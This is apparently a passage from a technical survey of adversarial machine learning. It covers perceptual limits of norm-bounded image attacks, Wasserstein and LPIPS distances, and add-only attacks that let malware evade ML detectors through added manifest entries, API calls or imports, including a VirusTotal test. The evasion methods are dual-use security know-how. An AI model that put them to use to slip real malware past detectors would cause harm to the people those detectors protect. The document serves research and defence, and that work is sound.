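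People agreed on a new digit in about half of the L0 images, but the exact figure is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues count 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 instead of 100. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 for the first group, which brings the total to 100, but its table also has 55%. The 2019 text and table also differ for L∞ at 0.3, with 14 in the text and 21 in the table.

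The robust models did badly on the images that changed class. A classifier designed to resist L0 changes agreed with people on 38% of the L0 examples, against 80% for an undefended network. A network adversarially trained for an L∞ bound of 0.3 got none of the 21 successful examples at that bound right, while the undefended network got a third right. However, these comparisons depend on the choice of undefended network. The undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 examples, slightly less than two of the robust models, and on none of the L∞ examples.

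Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a series of networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

The attack also affected a certified defence, which was mathematically proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it matched people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even on images where it should change.

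### Why too large a ball forces errors

Consider a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within distance ε of an image x, a region known as a ball. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into another class in people's eyes. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues then has four steps:

1. Some image x₂ of another class lies at distance ε*(x) from x.
2. Norms do not match human judgement, so for some x there is also an image x₁ that shows the same thing as x but lies farther away than x₂.
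3. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball does not reach x₁, and the classifier may get x₁ wrong through excessive sensitivity.
4. If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂. The classifier gives x₂ the same label as x, and is therefore wrong.

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose shifting the original 3 slightly sideways changes 60 pixels. A classifier that labels the original correctly and keeps that label when up to 60 pixels change will also label the shifted 3 correctly, but it will mistake the 5 for a 3. If it is only guaranteed to keep the label for up to 19 changed pixels, it can tell the 3 from the 5, but it may mislabel the shifted 3.

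A classifier with a small ball might still label x₁ correctly, because it can generalise beyond the ball, but a large ball makes the error on x₂ unavoidable. The argument is therefore a reason to reject a particular ε only where the ball reaches an image that people would label differently.

L∞ budgets for MNIST come close to an absolute limit of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform mid-grey image, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. A classifier whose label stays constant within this budget around every digit would have to give that image all ten labels. At 0.4, the attacker can still reduce a white digit on black to a light grey digit on a slightly darker grey.

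A model can nevertheless score well at 0.4, because the dataset lacks images that lie between digits of different classes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a set of lecture slides, looks for pairs of MNIST digits from different classes that are close together. The closest pair by L0, a 3 and a 7, differ in only 63 pixels but have an L∞ distance of 1.0, the largest possible. The slides therefore favor L∞, since the other norms place some digits of different classes closer together than a digit and its noisy copy. But people can also label images that lie between the digits in the dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues constructed such images.

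MNIST digits are also centred and straightened, which makes some superficial features reliable. For example, the number of pixels brighter than mid-grey predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even under L∞ changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made such features less useful and made the models agree more with human labels, but models trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

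The evidence is thinner for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. They also cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and CIFAR-10 defences that aim to resist changes of 32/255, which is enough to blend one class into another. The L∞ values are four times the usual budgets for the two datasets, and the pineapple also exceeds the usual ImageNet limit, so these examples are stronger evidence against larger budgets than against the current ones.

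### Attackers who need no small change

The mismatch with perception matters for security only if attackers have to fool perception in the first place. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what their input must preserve, and look for a realistic case of each:

| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Be indistinguishable from a given original | none found |
| Keep the content of a given original | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
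| Look unsuspicious | a disguise that defeats face recognition without alerting guards |
| Carry some required content | spam or malware |
| Nothing | unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping and obvious distortion because they want the attacker to succeed. Spammers compose images from scratch instead of perturbing a randomly chosen email. Gilmer and colleagues found some cases in which an attacker would benefit from a less visible change, but none in which the change had to be invisible.

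They apply the same test to the motivating examples in defence papers. The best known is a stop sign with a subtle perturbation that misleads a self-driving car. Someone who wants cars to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which requires no machine learning and works in any light. The car must cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also blows signs down.

An attacker may not need to change the input at all, and can instead submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training usually makes it easier, because it makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images.

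Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with the others and set out his view in a separate subsection. He argues that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. He concludes that designers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect an attacker to be present. In the comparison he cites, a robust model was worth its lost accuracy only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

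Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend norm bounds as a minimum standard. They concede that the threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well. But it is precise enough that other researchers can refute a claim of robustness within a stated ε by finding a higher failure rate than the one claimed. They also argue that a classifier that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who have more freedom.

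That inference holds only if a real attacker could make every change in the norm ball and every image in the ball keeps its label. Both conditions plausibly hold when an attacker who controls a photograph's pixels changes them by a few brightness levels. The second fails for MNIST at 0.4, where some images no longer keep their label and the model is correct to change its answer. Even where both hold, passing the test is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report that the creators of the norm-bounded problem meant it as a toy version whose solution would carry over to harder problems. In practice, the best defences optimised the norm metric directly and did not carry over.

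### Wasserstein distance

One replacement measures how far brightness has to move. The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a pile of material spread over the pixels, and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one pile into another:

W(x, x′) = min over π of Σ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the weight on each unit moved, such as the distance between the two pixels. The plan π must account for all the brightness in x and produce exactly x′.

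If the only white pixel in a black image moves, the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distances are the same whether it moves one place or twenty, because two pixels change completely either way. The Wasserstein distance is twenty times larger for the longer move. A small Wasserstein budget therefore allows slight shifts and distortions that norm bounds exclude. In this form, the Wasserstein distance cannot compare an image with a brightened copy, because both must have the same total brightness.

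Attacks need to project onto the allowed set, but clipping no longer works because each pixel's permitted change depends on where its brightness moves. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) approximates the projection by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until they match the required totals. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) checked these projections with an exact solver at budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. The true distances were always much smaller than the budget, so the attack was substantially weaker than it could be. Robust accuracy measured with the original attack is therefore likely too high, as it was for L1 attacks that used the wrong projection.

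### Learned perceptual distance

The other replacement compares images through a neural network. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to an image classifier and compares the activations in its layers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define it as

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

To compute φ(x), Laidlaw and colleagues scale the activations at each position in a layer to length 1, divide them by the square root of the number of positions in that layer, and join all the layers into one vector. The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit human judgements, but they leave the weights out because the distance tracks human vision well without them.

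An online study compared LPIPS distance with human perception for seven types of perturbation, including L2, L∞, spatial distortion and recolouring, each at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with how noticeable people found the changes across all seven types, so it can put different kinds of attack on a common scale, which no single Lp norm does.

The attacker still maximizes the classifier's loss, now under the bound d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The paper's strongest attack subtracts a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), from the loss and adjusts λ until the image stays within the limit. This attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier tested to 2.4% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

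Training against a faster version of this attack made classifiers robust to changes not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues counted an ImageNet-100 image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five of their other attacks: L2, L∞, spatial distortion, recolouring and an attack based on JPEG compression.

| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| L∞ adversarial training | 0.5% |
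| L2 adversarial training | 12.3% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 32.5% |

The perceptual model still failed on two-thirds of the images, but it did far better than models trained for a single norm.

The network that measures a learned distance can make mistakes, and in one version of the attack it is the classifier under attack. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that it is circular to judge networks by a measure that depends on a network. Tramèr and colleagues show a more basic problem, which is that finding a perfect distance is as hard as solving the classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, by picking the nearest example.

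Hand-designed similarity measures such as SSIM don't reliably reflect an image's meaning either. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse photograph and its slightly rotated copy. Two portraits with different faces scored higher (0.95) than a portrait and its noisy copy (0.87).

### Perceptual alignment in recent work

Since 2025, researchers have used perceptual measures more often but have not agreed on one. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combines several norm-based attacks and sets the budget with measures such as SSIM and LPIPS instead of a norm. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers still usually choose p without studying how it affects the way the perturbation looks.

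*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits how much an L1 attack may change any single value, and checks the results with LPIPS and a similar learned measure. It treats a lower score only as evidence of less measured distortion, not as proof that people cannot see the change. Such proof requires human judges, and *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for human evaluation of attacks with no norm bound.

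Researchers also disagree about whether norm-bounded robustness brings classifiers closer to human perception. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that it does. The paper takes the set of all inputs that a network classifies as a given concept and estimates its dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an input can vary without leaving the set. For the image-and-text model CLIP, samples from the set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise, which suggests that the set is far larger than a person's would be. More robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, which the paper interprets as closer alignment with people.

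*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compares robust ImageNet classifiers with people more directly, and finds that the classifiers can draw category boundaries in substantially different places than people do. The two findings are compatible, since robust networks may be closer to people than ordinary ones and still differ from them a great deal. The second study covers only existing models built for a single L∞ budget, so it cannot establish which part of their training caused the differences, or whether models trained with a perceptual distance would also differ from people in this way.

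## Features that can be added but not removed

Altered software has to keep working rather than look the same. Most studies of software use the add-only constraint, which lets the attacker switch features on but never off.

### Why additions are safer than removals

A Windows program lists the operating system functions it uses in an import table, and Windows looks up their addresses when the program starts. Adding an entry that no instruction uses changes the table but not what the program does. Removing an entry is riskier, because the instructions that call the function are still there. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, give the example of WriteFile, the function that writes data to disk. Removing its entry stops a program from writing files normally and may break malware that depends on it.

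Android apps contain a comparable list, the manifest, which declares an app's components, the permissions it requests and other information the system needs to run it. Adding a request for camera access does not make an app take pictures, but deleting that request from an app that does take pictures stops the camera function from working.

An attacker who can rewrite the program can still remove features. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, discuss earlier attacks that also delete features, based on the argument that malware authors can achieve the same behaviour in another way. They accept that this might be true, but point out that it takes far more effort than adding an unused feature.

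### The rule for 0/1 features

Let x be a vector of d features, each 0 or 1, and let I be the index set, the list of features that the attacker can add without affecting the program. The add-only constraint then gives the allowed set

A(x) = { x′ ∈ {0,1}ᵈ : x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside I }

If a feature vector x lacks n of the features in I, it has 2ⁿ allowed versions, including x itself, so the number depends on the starting vector. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a three-feature example in which (1, 0, 0) has four allowed versions and (0, 1, 1) has two.

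The rule also works in only one direction. An attacker can turn (1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 0) but not the reverse. A norm gives the same distance in both directions, so no norm bound can replace the add-only constraint.

Norms also behave differently on 0/1 vectors, because each feature either stays the same or changes by exactly 1:

- The L∞ distance is 1 as soon as any feature changes. With ε below 1, the L∞ ball around x contains no other 0/1 vector, and with ε at 1 or above it contains all of them.
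- The L0 and L1 distances both equal the number of changed features.
- The L2 distance is the square root of that number.

The usual L∞ bound for images, 8/255, would forbid every change to a 0/1 vector, because changing any feature changes its value by 1. Grosse and colleagues reject L∞ for this reason and limit the L1 norm, while Podschwadt and Takabi limit L0. The two limits are identical on these vectors, since both norms count the changed features.

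### A detector with six API features

Suppose a linear detector starts at a bias of −1, adds a weight for each API call that a program makes, and flags the program if the total is above 0:

| API call | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.9 |

Malware that uses A and B scores −1 + 2 + 1.5 = 2.5. The attacker may add any combination of the other four calls, which gives 16 allowed vectors.

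| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | flagged |
| Add E | 1.3 | flagged |
| Add E and F | 0.4 | flagged |
| Add D, E and F | −0.4 | evades |
| Add C, D, E and F | 0.6 | flagged |
| Drop A, add E | −0.7 | evades, but breaks the add-only rule |

E and F have the most negative weights, so no other pair of additions lowers the score further, and any two additions leave a score of at least 0.4. Of the 16 allowed vectors, only the one with exactly D, E and F added evades the detector.

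An attacker who could also remove calls would need only two changes. Five of the 15 possible pairs of changes bring the score below 0, and each of the five removes A or B, calls that the malware may need.

The add-only constraint also limits how far the score can fall, because once the attacker has added every call with a negative weight, further additions cannot lower it. If F were outside the index set, the lowest possible score would be 0.5, and the detector would catch this malware whatever the attacker's budget. A detector with no negative weights would be immune to additions, as a later section discusses.

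### Greedy additions to Android apps

Grosse and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. DREBIN describes each app with 545,333 binary features, extracted from its manifest and code without running it. The attack could add only manifest features, about 234,000 of the total, because each takes just one extra line in the manifest. Even a limit of 20 additions leaves around 10⁸⁹ combinations, so the attacker needs a search method.

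Their networks have two outputs that add up to 1, one for "benign" and one for "malicious". The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it makes the best-looking single addition at each step:

1. Calculate how fast the benign output rises with each feature.
2. Find the feature with the highest rate among those that are in the index set and absent from the app.
3. Give up if that rate is not positive. Otherwise, switch the feature on.
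4. Repeat until the network classifies the app as benign or the attack reaches the limit.

On the six-API detector, the algorithm adds E, F and D in that order and finds the smallest evading change. It isn't guaranteed to do so on a neural network, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but the attacker has to change a feature from 0 to 1, and the output may behave differently along the way. Recalculating the derivatives after each addition improves later choices, but the algorithm never reverses an addition. It can also miss two features that help only in combination, because neither looks useful alone.

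Grosse and colleagues measured the evasion rate, the share of previously detected malware that the network classified as benign after they added features. Their 2016 preprint gives the rate as "up to 85%" in the introduction. Its full results cover 35 network configurations, with rates from 35% to 84% and an average of 10.5 to 17.8 added features. The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), reports 63%.

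The lower number describes a single detector, while the 85% was the highest rate among many, so the difference does not mean that the attack had become weaker. In the preprint, networks with two layers of 200 neurons, which offered the best balance of errors, already had evasion rates of 63% to 78%.

The 2017 abstract claims that the technique guarantees that the malware still works. This guarantee depends on the argument that extra manifest lines are harmless. The preprint reports results only for feature vectors and describes no test in which altered apps ran.

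The result depends strongly on which features the attacker may add. When Grosse and colleagues trained a network on manifest features alone, so that the attacker could add every feature the network used, the evasion rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. Limiting additions to the manifest is also a simplification, because an attacker can add code to the app itself. *Android HIV* (2018) reports that such an attack reduced detection by DREBIN's original classifier from 97% to 0%.

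Most of the other ways Grosse and colleagues reduced the number of features also made evasion easier. They suggest that each remaining feature then has more influence on the result. Podschwadt and Takabi found the attack much less effective after cutting DREBIN to 500 features. With a limit of 25 additions, 33% of the malware evaded their network, including 5.6% that it missed even without the attack. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that a smaller set of features leaves the attacker fewer options. The two studies used different networks and selected features differently, so they do not show whether using fewer features helps the defender.

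Podschwadt and Takabi also tested attacks that remove features. On the same 500-feature network, 32.8% of the malware evaded detection when the attack only added features, 25.4% when it only removed them, and 27.0% when it alternated between the two. Allowing removals as well as additions never weakens the best possible attack, so the lower rate for alternating comes from the search, which must remove a feature at every other step even when adding one would help more.

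### Detectors based on API calls

Hu and Tan considered a black-box attacker who also knows which API features the detector uses. Their system, MalGAN, uses two neural networks. The substitute detector learns to reproduce the real detector's classifications, and the generator learns which features to add so that the substitute classifies malware as benign.

The generator receives a malware vector m and ten random numbers, which let it produce different versions of the same malware. For each API feature it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and MalGAN rounds these numbers to a 0/1 vector o′. The altered vector is

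m′ = m OR o′

so a feature is present if it was there originally or if the generator added it. The generator cannot remove anything, whatever its output. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training MalGAN replaces m′ with the larger of m and the unrounded output for each feature. The generator therefore gets a learning signal only for features that the original malware lacks.

Hu and Tan's experiments used 160 API features and 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. They attacked six detectors, including random forests, support vector machines and a neural network. On test programs, detection rates were 92% to 96% before the attack and at most 0.2% after it. When the attacker and the detector trained on different programs, detection rates after the attack were at most 2.1%.

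The search method again mattered as much as the constraint. Hu and Tan also tried the greedy algorithm of Grosse and colleagues on the random forest, using a substitute network to compute the gradients. This attack followed the same add-only rule, but the forest still caught 91% of the altered test malware.

Retraining the random forest on MalGAN's output restored detection to 100%. Hu and Tan then retrained the generator against the new detector, and detection dropped to 0% again. They repeated both steps ten times with the same result.

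MalGAN does not limit how many features it adds, and its success depends on the data. Podschwadt and Takabi ran it on DREBIN with 500 features. It changed 227 of them on average, and the detector caught every altered sample. On a small dataset with 330 permission features, it changed 164 on average, and 77% of the malware evaded detection.

#### Additions recorded in run logs

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector developed at the security company McAfee. Its 491 features came from logs of the API calls that programs made. The detector used the number of calls, scaled to between 0 and 1, rather than only whether a call appeared. An attacker could therefore raise a feature gradually, or raise one that was already present.

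Huang and colleagues, with full knowledge of the detector, cut its detection rate to 9.9% by raising 12 features by 0.1 each. They then attacked without access to the detector, using a substitute model with the same features, and reduced detection to 14.7% by raising two features. When the substitute used 0/1 features instead of scaled counts, the detector still caught 69.5% of the altered malware. These figures cover all 28,874 malware samples in the test, including those the detector would have missed without any change.

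They also tried the attack on one real sample. A security researcher added one API call to its source code, and the detector's confidence that it was malware fell from 98.43% to 88.88%. Adding the same call eight times reduced the confidence to 0%. If the features had recorded only whether a call was present, the seven repetitions would have had no effect. The paper does not mention checking that the modified malware still worked.

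Adversarial training raised the detection of altered samples from 30.4% to 93.1% without worsening performance on ordinary programs. However, the same kind of attack produced the altered samples for both training and testing. Huang and colleagues say that defending against a strong attacker who adapts to the new detector is an open challenge.

#### A 2026 study of added imports

*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) applies the same constraint to Windows executables. Its dataset contains 3,799 programs, of which 678 are malware and the rest are benign software in five categories, such as office tools and security tools. Each feature records whether a program imports a particular Windows function. The attack is designed to make malware resemble the benign category it is already most similar to.

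Their generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds a new vector from the compressed form. It gives each feature a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output is

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)sᵢ

If the program already has import i, the value for that import stays at 1. Otherwise, the value is the import's score, sᵢ. The attack then adds the k absent imports with the highest scores.

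Dautartas and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones, which added either the most common imports of the chosen benign category or random imports. The detector caught 87.5% of the malware before any change. The table gives the share it caught afterwards, averaged over 20 runs:

| Added imports | Chosen by the autoencoder | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
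| 10 | 58.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding 20 imports let about two-thirds of the previously detected malware evade the detector. The choice of imports mattered far more than the number, since adding 50 random ones had almost no effect. The autoencoder's results had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs at 20 imports.

Dautartas and colleagues also added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans them with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, though at least 12 engines still flagged each altered file. The test had no control group, such as the same files with random imports, so part of the drop may come from the changes to the file structure rather than from the imports.

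They designed the altered files so that all the original calls would still reach the right functions, but they do not report running the files to confirm it. The evidence from real programs is thin in all four studies:

| Study | Features | Additions | Real programs altered | Reported check of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2016 | Android manifest entries | up to 20 | none | none |
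| Hu and Tan | 160 API calls | no limit | none | none |
| Huang and colleagues | 491 scaled API counts | 2 or 12 features in the main results | one | none |
| Dautartas and colleagues | Windows imports | 5 to 50 | ten | none |

### Turning bits into fractions and back

The greedy algorithm adds one feature at a time. Al-Dujaili and colleagues instead adapted projected gradient descent, the standard image attack, to 0/1 features. They treat each bit as a fraction while the attack is running and round it at the end:

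1. Start from the malware's vector x and allow every feature to take any value from 0 to 1.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, and move each feature by 0.02 up or down according to the gradient's sign, without leaving the range.
3. Repeat this 50 times, which is just enough for a feature to go from 0 to 1.
4. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
5. Restore any original feature that the attack has switched off.
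6. Keep the new vector if its loss is higher than the original's.

Suppose a feature rises for 40 steps and falls for 10, ending at 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.5 rounds it to 1. With randomised rounding, the attack draws a separate threshold for each feature, so this one has a 60% chance of becoming 1.

On the six-API detector, D, E and F rise to 1, C stays at 0, and A and B fall to 0. Step 5 restores A and B, which gives the evading vector with a score of −0.4. Restoring them at the end works because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient can change as A and B fall, so later steps may suit a program without A and B, which the attacker is not allowed to produce.

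Al-Dujaili and colleagues also tested two attacks that keep every feature at 0 or 1. At each step, the first adds every absent feature whose derivative is at least the root mean square of all the derivatives, ‖∇L‖₂/√m, where m is the number of features. The second adds only the feature with the largest derivative, so it can add at most 50 features in 50 steps. Both attacks keep the highest-loss vector they found.

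#### Adversarial training with 22,761 features

The detector was a neural network with 22,761 features, one for each API call found in a collection of Windows programs. The allowed set included every vector that keeps the malware's original features, with no limit on how many others are added. For a program that uses 100 of these calls, the set contains 2²²⁶⁶¹ vectors.

For adversarial training, Al-Dujaili and colleagues used the same min-max objective as for images, but altered only the malware, since authors of benign software have no reason to want a false alarm. They trained a separate network with each attack and then tested every network against all the attacks. The table gives the percentage of test malware that three of these networks classified as benign:

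| Attack used in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on one addition per step | Trained on randomised rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 99.7 | 99.5 | 7.0 |
| Randomised rounding | 99.7 | 99.5 | 5.9 |
| Several additions per step | 99.7 | 91.8 | 5.9 |
| One addition per step | 41.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Method of Grosse and colleagues | 99.7 | 98.6 | 35.0 |

These percentages include malware that the network already missed before any alteration. The last figure in the table, 35.0%, therefore corresponds to an evasion rate of about 31% among samples the network would otherwise have caught.

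The network trained on one addition per step resisted that attack but almost none of the others. Its training had the same allowed set as the other networks' training, but the attack explored very little of it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimated how many different malware vectors each training method produced. Randomised rounding produced about four times as many as ordinary training, while one addition per step produced no measurable increase. They conclude that wider coverage makes a network more robust. But even four times as many vectors is a negligible fraction of the allowed set, so the network must generalise to versions that were not in its training.

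The most robust network also raised false alarms on 11.8% of benign programs, compared with 8.2% for ordinary training. It remained fairly vulnerable to the method of Grosse and colleagues, which increases the network's "benign" output instead of the loss. This weakness would not have appeared if the study had tested only the four attacks it introduced.

The near-total evasion of the ordinary network does not extend to every detector. When Podschwadt and Takabi ran both rounding attacks on their 500-feature DREBIN network, only 15% of the malware evaded detection, including the 5.6% that the network missed without an attack. On the small permission dataset, all of the malware evaded detection. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested feature vectors without building the corresponding programs.

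### Why the number of additions is a soft limit

In an image, a larger budget generally allows a more visible change, but adding unused imports to a program has no comparable effect. If 20 of them leave the program's behaviour unchanged, a 21st probably will too, so the need to keep the malware working does not determine how many the budget should allow.

The published limits on added features have other justifications. Grosse and colleagues chose 20 from statistics on DREBIN. Malicious apps there have 62 features on average, and a quarter have more than 83, so an average app with 20 additions has an unremarkable total of 82. Dautartas and colleagues limit the number because too many additions would make the change easy to notice. Neither argument gives a precise cut-off. In the 2026 dataset, malware has 111 imports on average, so adding 50 brings the total to 161. That is close to the average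 of 149 for administration tools and far below the 1,268 in one office program.

Additions can still require effort or increase the risk of detection. A manifest entry takes one line, but a call that must appear in a run log has to be executed, possibly many times. A very large number of imports could also become a warning sign if the detector uses the total. The effort and risk depend on the type of feature and on the detector, but a single limit on the count treats all additions alike.

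Robustness at one limit on additions is therefore weak evidence of robustness at the next. The six-API detector withstands any two additions but fails at three, although the third is no harder to make than the others. Detection rates for increasing numbers of additions are more informative than a result for one limit. For a linear detector, the result without any limit is also easy to calculate by adding every absent feature in the index set that has a negative weight. If the score is still above the threshold, no number of additions will let that malware evade the detector.

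## Counts, call sequences and features that depend on each other

A 0/1 feature can increase only once. Instead of 0/1 features, many malware detectors use counts of how often a program makes each call, or the order of the calls. One added call can then change several features and even lower some of them.

### Counts with a cap

Let cᵢ be the number of times a program makes call i, and uᵢ the highest count that the detector takes into account. If the attacker can add calls but not remove them, the allowed set is

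A(c) = { c′ : cᵢ ≤ c′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ and c′ᵢ is a whole number, for every i }

Biggio and colleagues used a set of this kind for PDF keywords. Li and colleagues combined lower and upper limits on malware features with a norm bound on the whole change.

An attacker has far more options with counts than with bits. With three call types, starting counts of (3, 0, 7) and a cap of 10, there are 8 × 11 × 4 = 352 allowed vectors. If the detector recorded only whether each call appears, the starting vector would be (1, 0, 1) and there would be two allowed vectors.

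The L0 and L1 norms are equal on bits but can differ on counts. Moving from (3, 0, 7) to (3, 5, 10) adds eight calls of two types, so the L1 distance is 8 and the L0 distance is 2. An L0 budget of 2 would let the attacker add calls of any two types up to the cap.

Projection is still simple. If a gradient step leads to (2.4, 4.6, 11.2), clipping gives (3, 4.6, 10) and rounding then gives (3, 5, 10). Rounding cannot move a value outside its interval, because the ends are whole numbers, but it can exceed the budget. Additions of 2.6, 2.6 and 2.8 just meet an L1 budget of 8, but each rounds to 3, for a total of 9.

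A defender can reduce this freedom by turning counts back into binary values. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, replace each count with 0 if it is below a threshold and with 1 otherwise. With a threshold of 5, a count of 7 already becomes 1, so adding calls has no effect. A count of 3 becomes 0 until the attacker adds a second call, and 1 from then on.

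### Shares of the total

Some detectors use each call type's share of all calls, hᵢ = cᵢ/N, where cᵢ is the number of calls of type i and N is the total. If 10 of a program's 100 calls are of one type, that type's share is 10%. Adding 100 calls of other types cuts it to 5%, although the attacker has removed no calls.

Applying the add-only constraint to the shares themselves would forbid every change, because shares add up to 1 and none can rise unless another falls. The constraint belongs on the counts, from which the attack then recalculates the shares. An attacker who adds at most k calls can move share i within

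cᵢ/(N + k) ≤ h′ᵢ ≤ (cᵢ + k)/(N + k)

For the call type with 10 of 100 calls and k = 100, the share can be anything from 5% to 55%. Each call type's share must stay within its own interval, but a combination of shares that meets this condition may still be impossible. If the program's other calls are of two types, with 30 and 60 calls, the three lower limits are 5%, 15% and 30%. No program can reach all three at once, because the shares must add up to 100% and these add up to only 50%.

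A norm bound on shares is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Reducing a call's share from 10% to 5% is the same change in any norm for short and long programs, but it takes 100 added calls in a program that makes 100 and a million in a program that makes a million.

### Pairs and triples of calls

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items, here API calls. Detectors that count pairs and triples of calls capture some of the order in which a program does things. Suppose a program makes the calls X, A, B, Y and the attacker inserts C between A and B:

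| Runs counted | Removed | Created |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls | none | C |
| Pairs | AB | AC, CB |
| Triples | XAB, ABY | XAC, ACB, CBY |

When the features count runs of one, two and three calls, inserting a call C in the middle of a sequence changes nine counts and lowers three of them. In general, an insertion in the middle removes n − 1 runs of length n and creates n. Adding C at the end only raises three counts, so it satisfies the add-only constraint, while inserting it in the middle violates it. If the features record only whether a run occurs, inserting C between A and B clears the bit for AB only when that pair appears nowhere else in the program.

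These dependencies can be written as equations. Let n(a, b) be the number of times call b directly follows call a. Every time the program makes call a, some call precedes it and another follows it, except at the two ends of the sequence. For every call a that is neither the first nor the last,

Σ_b n(a, b) = Σ_b n(b, a)

An attack that raises only the count for CB breaks this rule, because C now starts a pair without ending one. The resulting vector can come from a real sequence only if C is the first call. A box constraint cannot rule it out, since each count is within its own limits. The most direct solution is to search over insertions into the sequence and compute the n-grams from the result, so every vector the attack considers is consistent.

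In DREBIN, the features that list the permissions an app actually uses depend on the permissions it requests and the restricted API calls in its code. Li and colleagues therefore don't let the attacker add or remove these features. This is a simplification, since changing a requested permission or an API call can change them as a side effect.

### The AICS 2019 challenge

MIT Lincoln Laboratory set a public test on n-gram features for the 2019 workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS). Participants had to sort Windows malware into five classes: viruses, worms, trojans, packed malware and adware. The organisers ran each program, recorded its API calls and provided 106,428 features based on single calls, pairs and triples. They replaced the call names with numbers but kept the structure of each feature, so "101;102;103" meant those three calls in that order.

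The training set had 12,536 unaltered examples. The 3,133 test examples included altered ones, but participants did not know which ones or how the organisers had made them. Li and colleagues noticed negative values in the first version of the test set. A program cannot make a call fewer than zero times, so these values indicated altered examples. They also suggest that the organisers had changed feature vectors rather than programs. The organisers then issued a revised test set without negative values.

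The challenge's score was the harmonic mean of two macro F1 scores, one on altered examples and one on unaltered examples. The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms in each class, then averages over the classes with equal weight.

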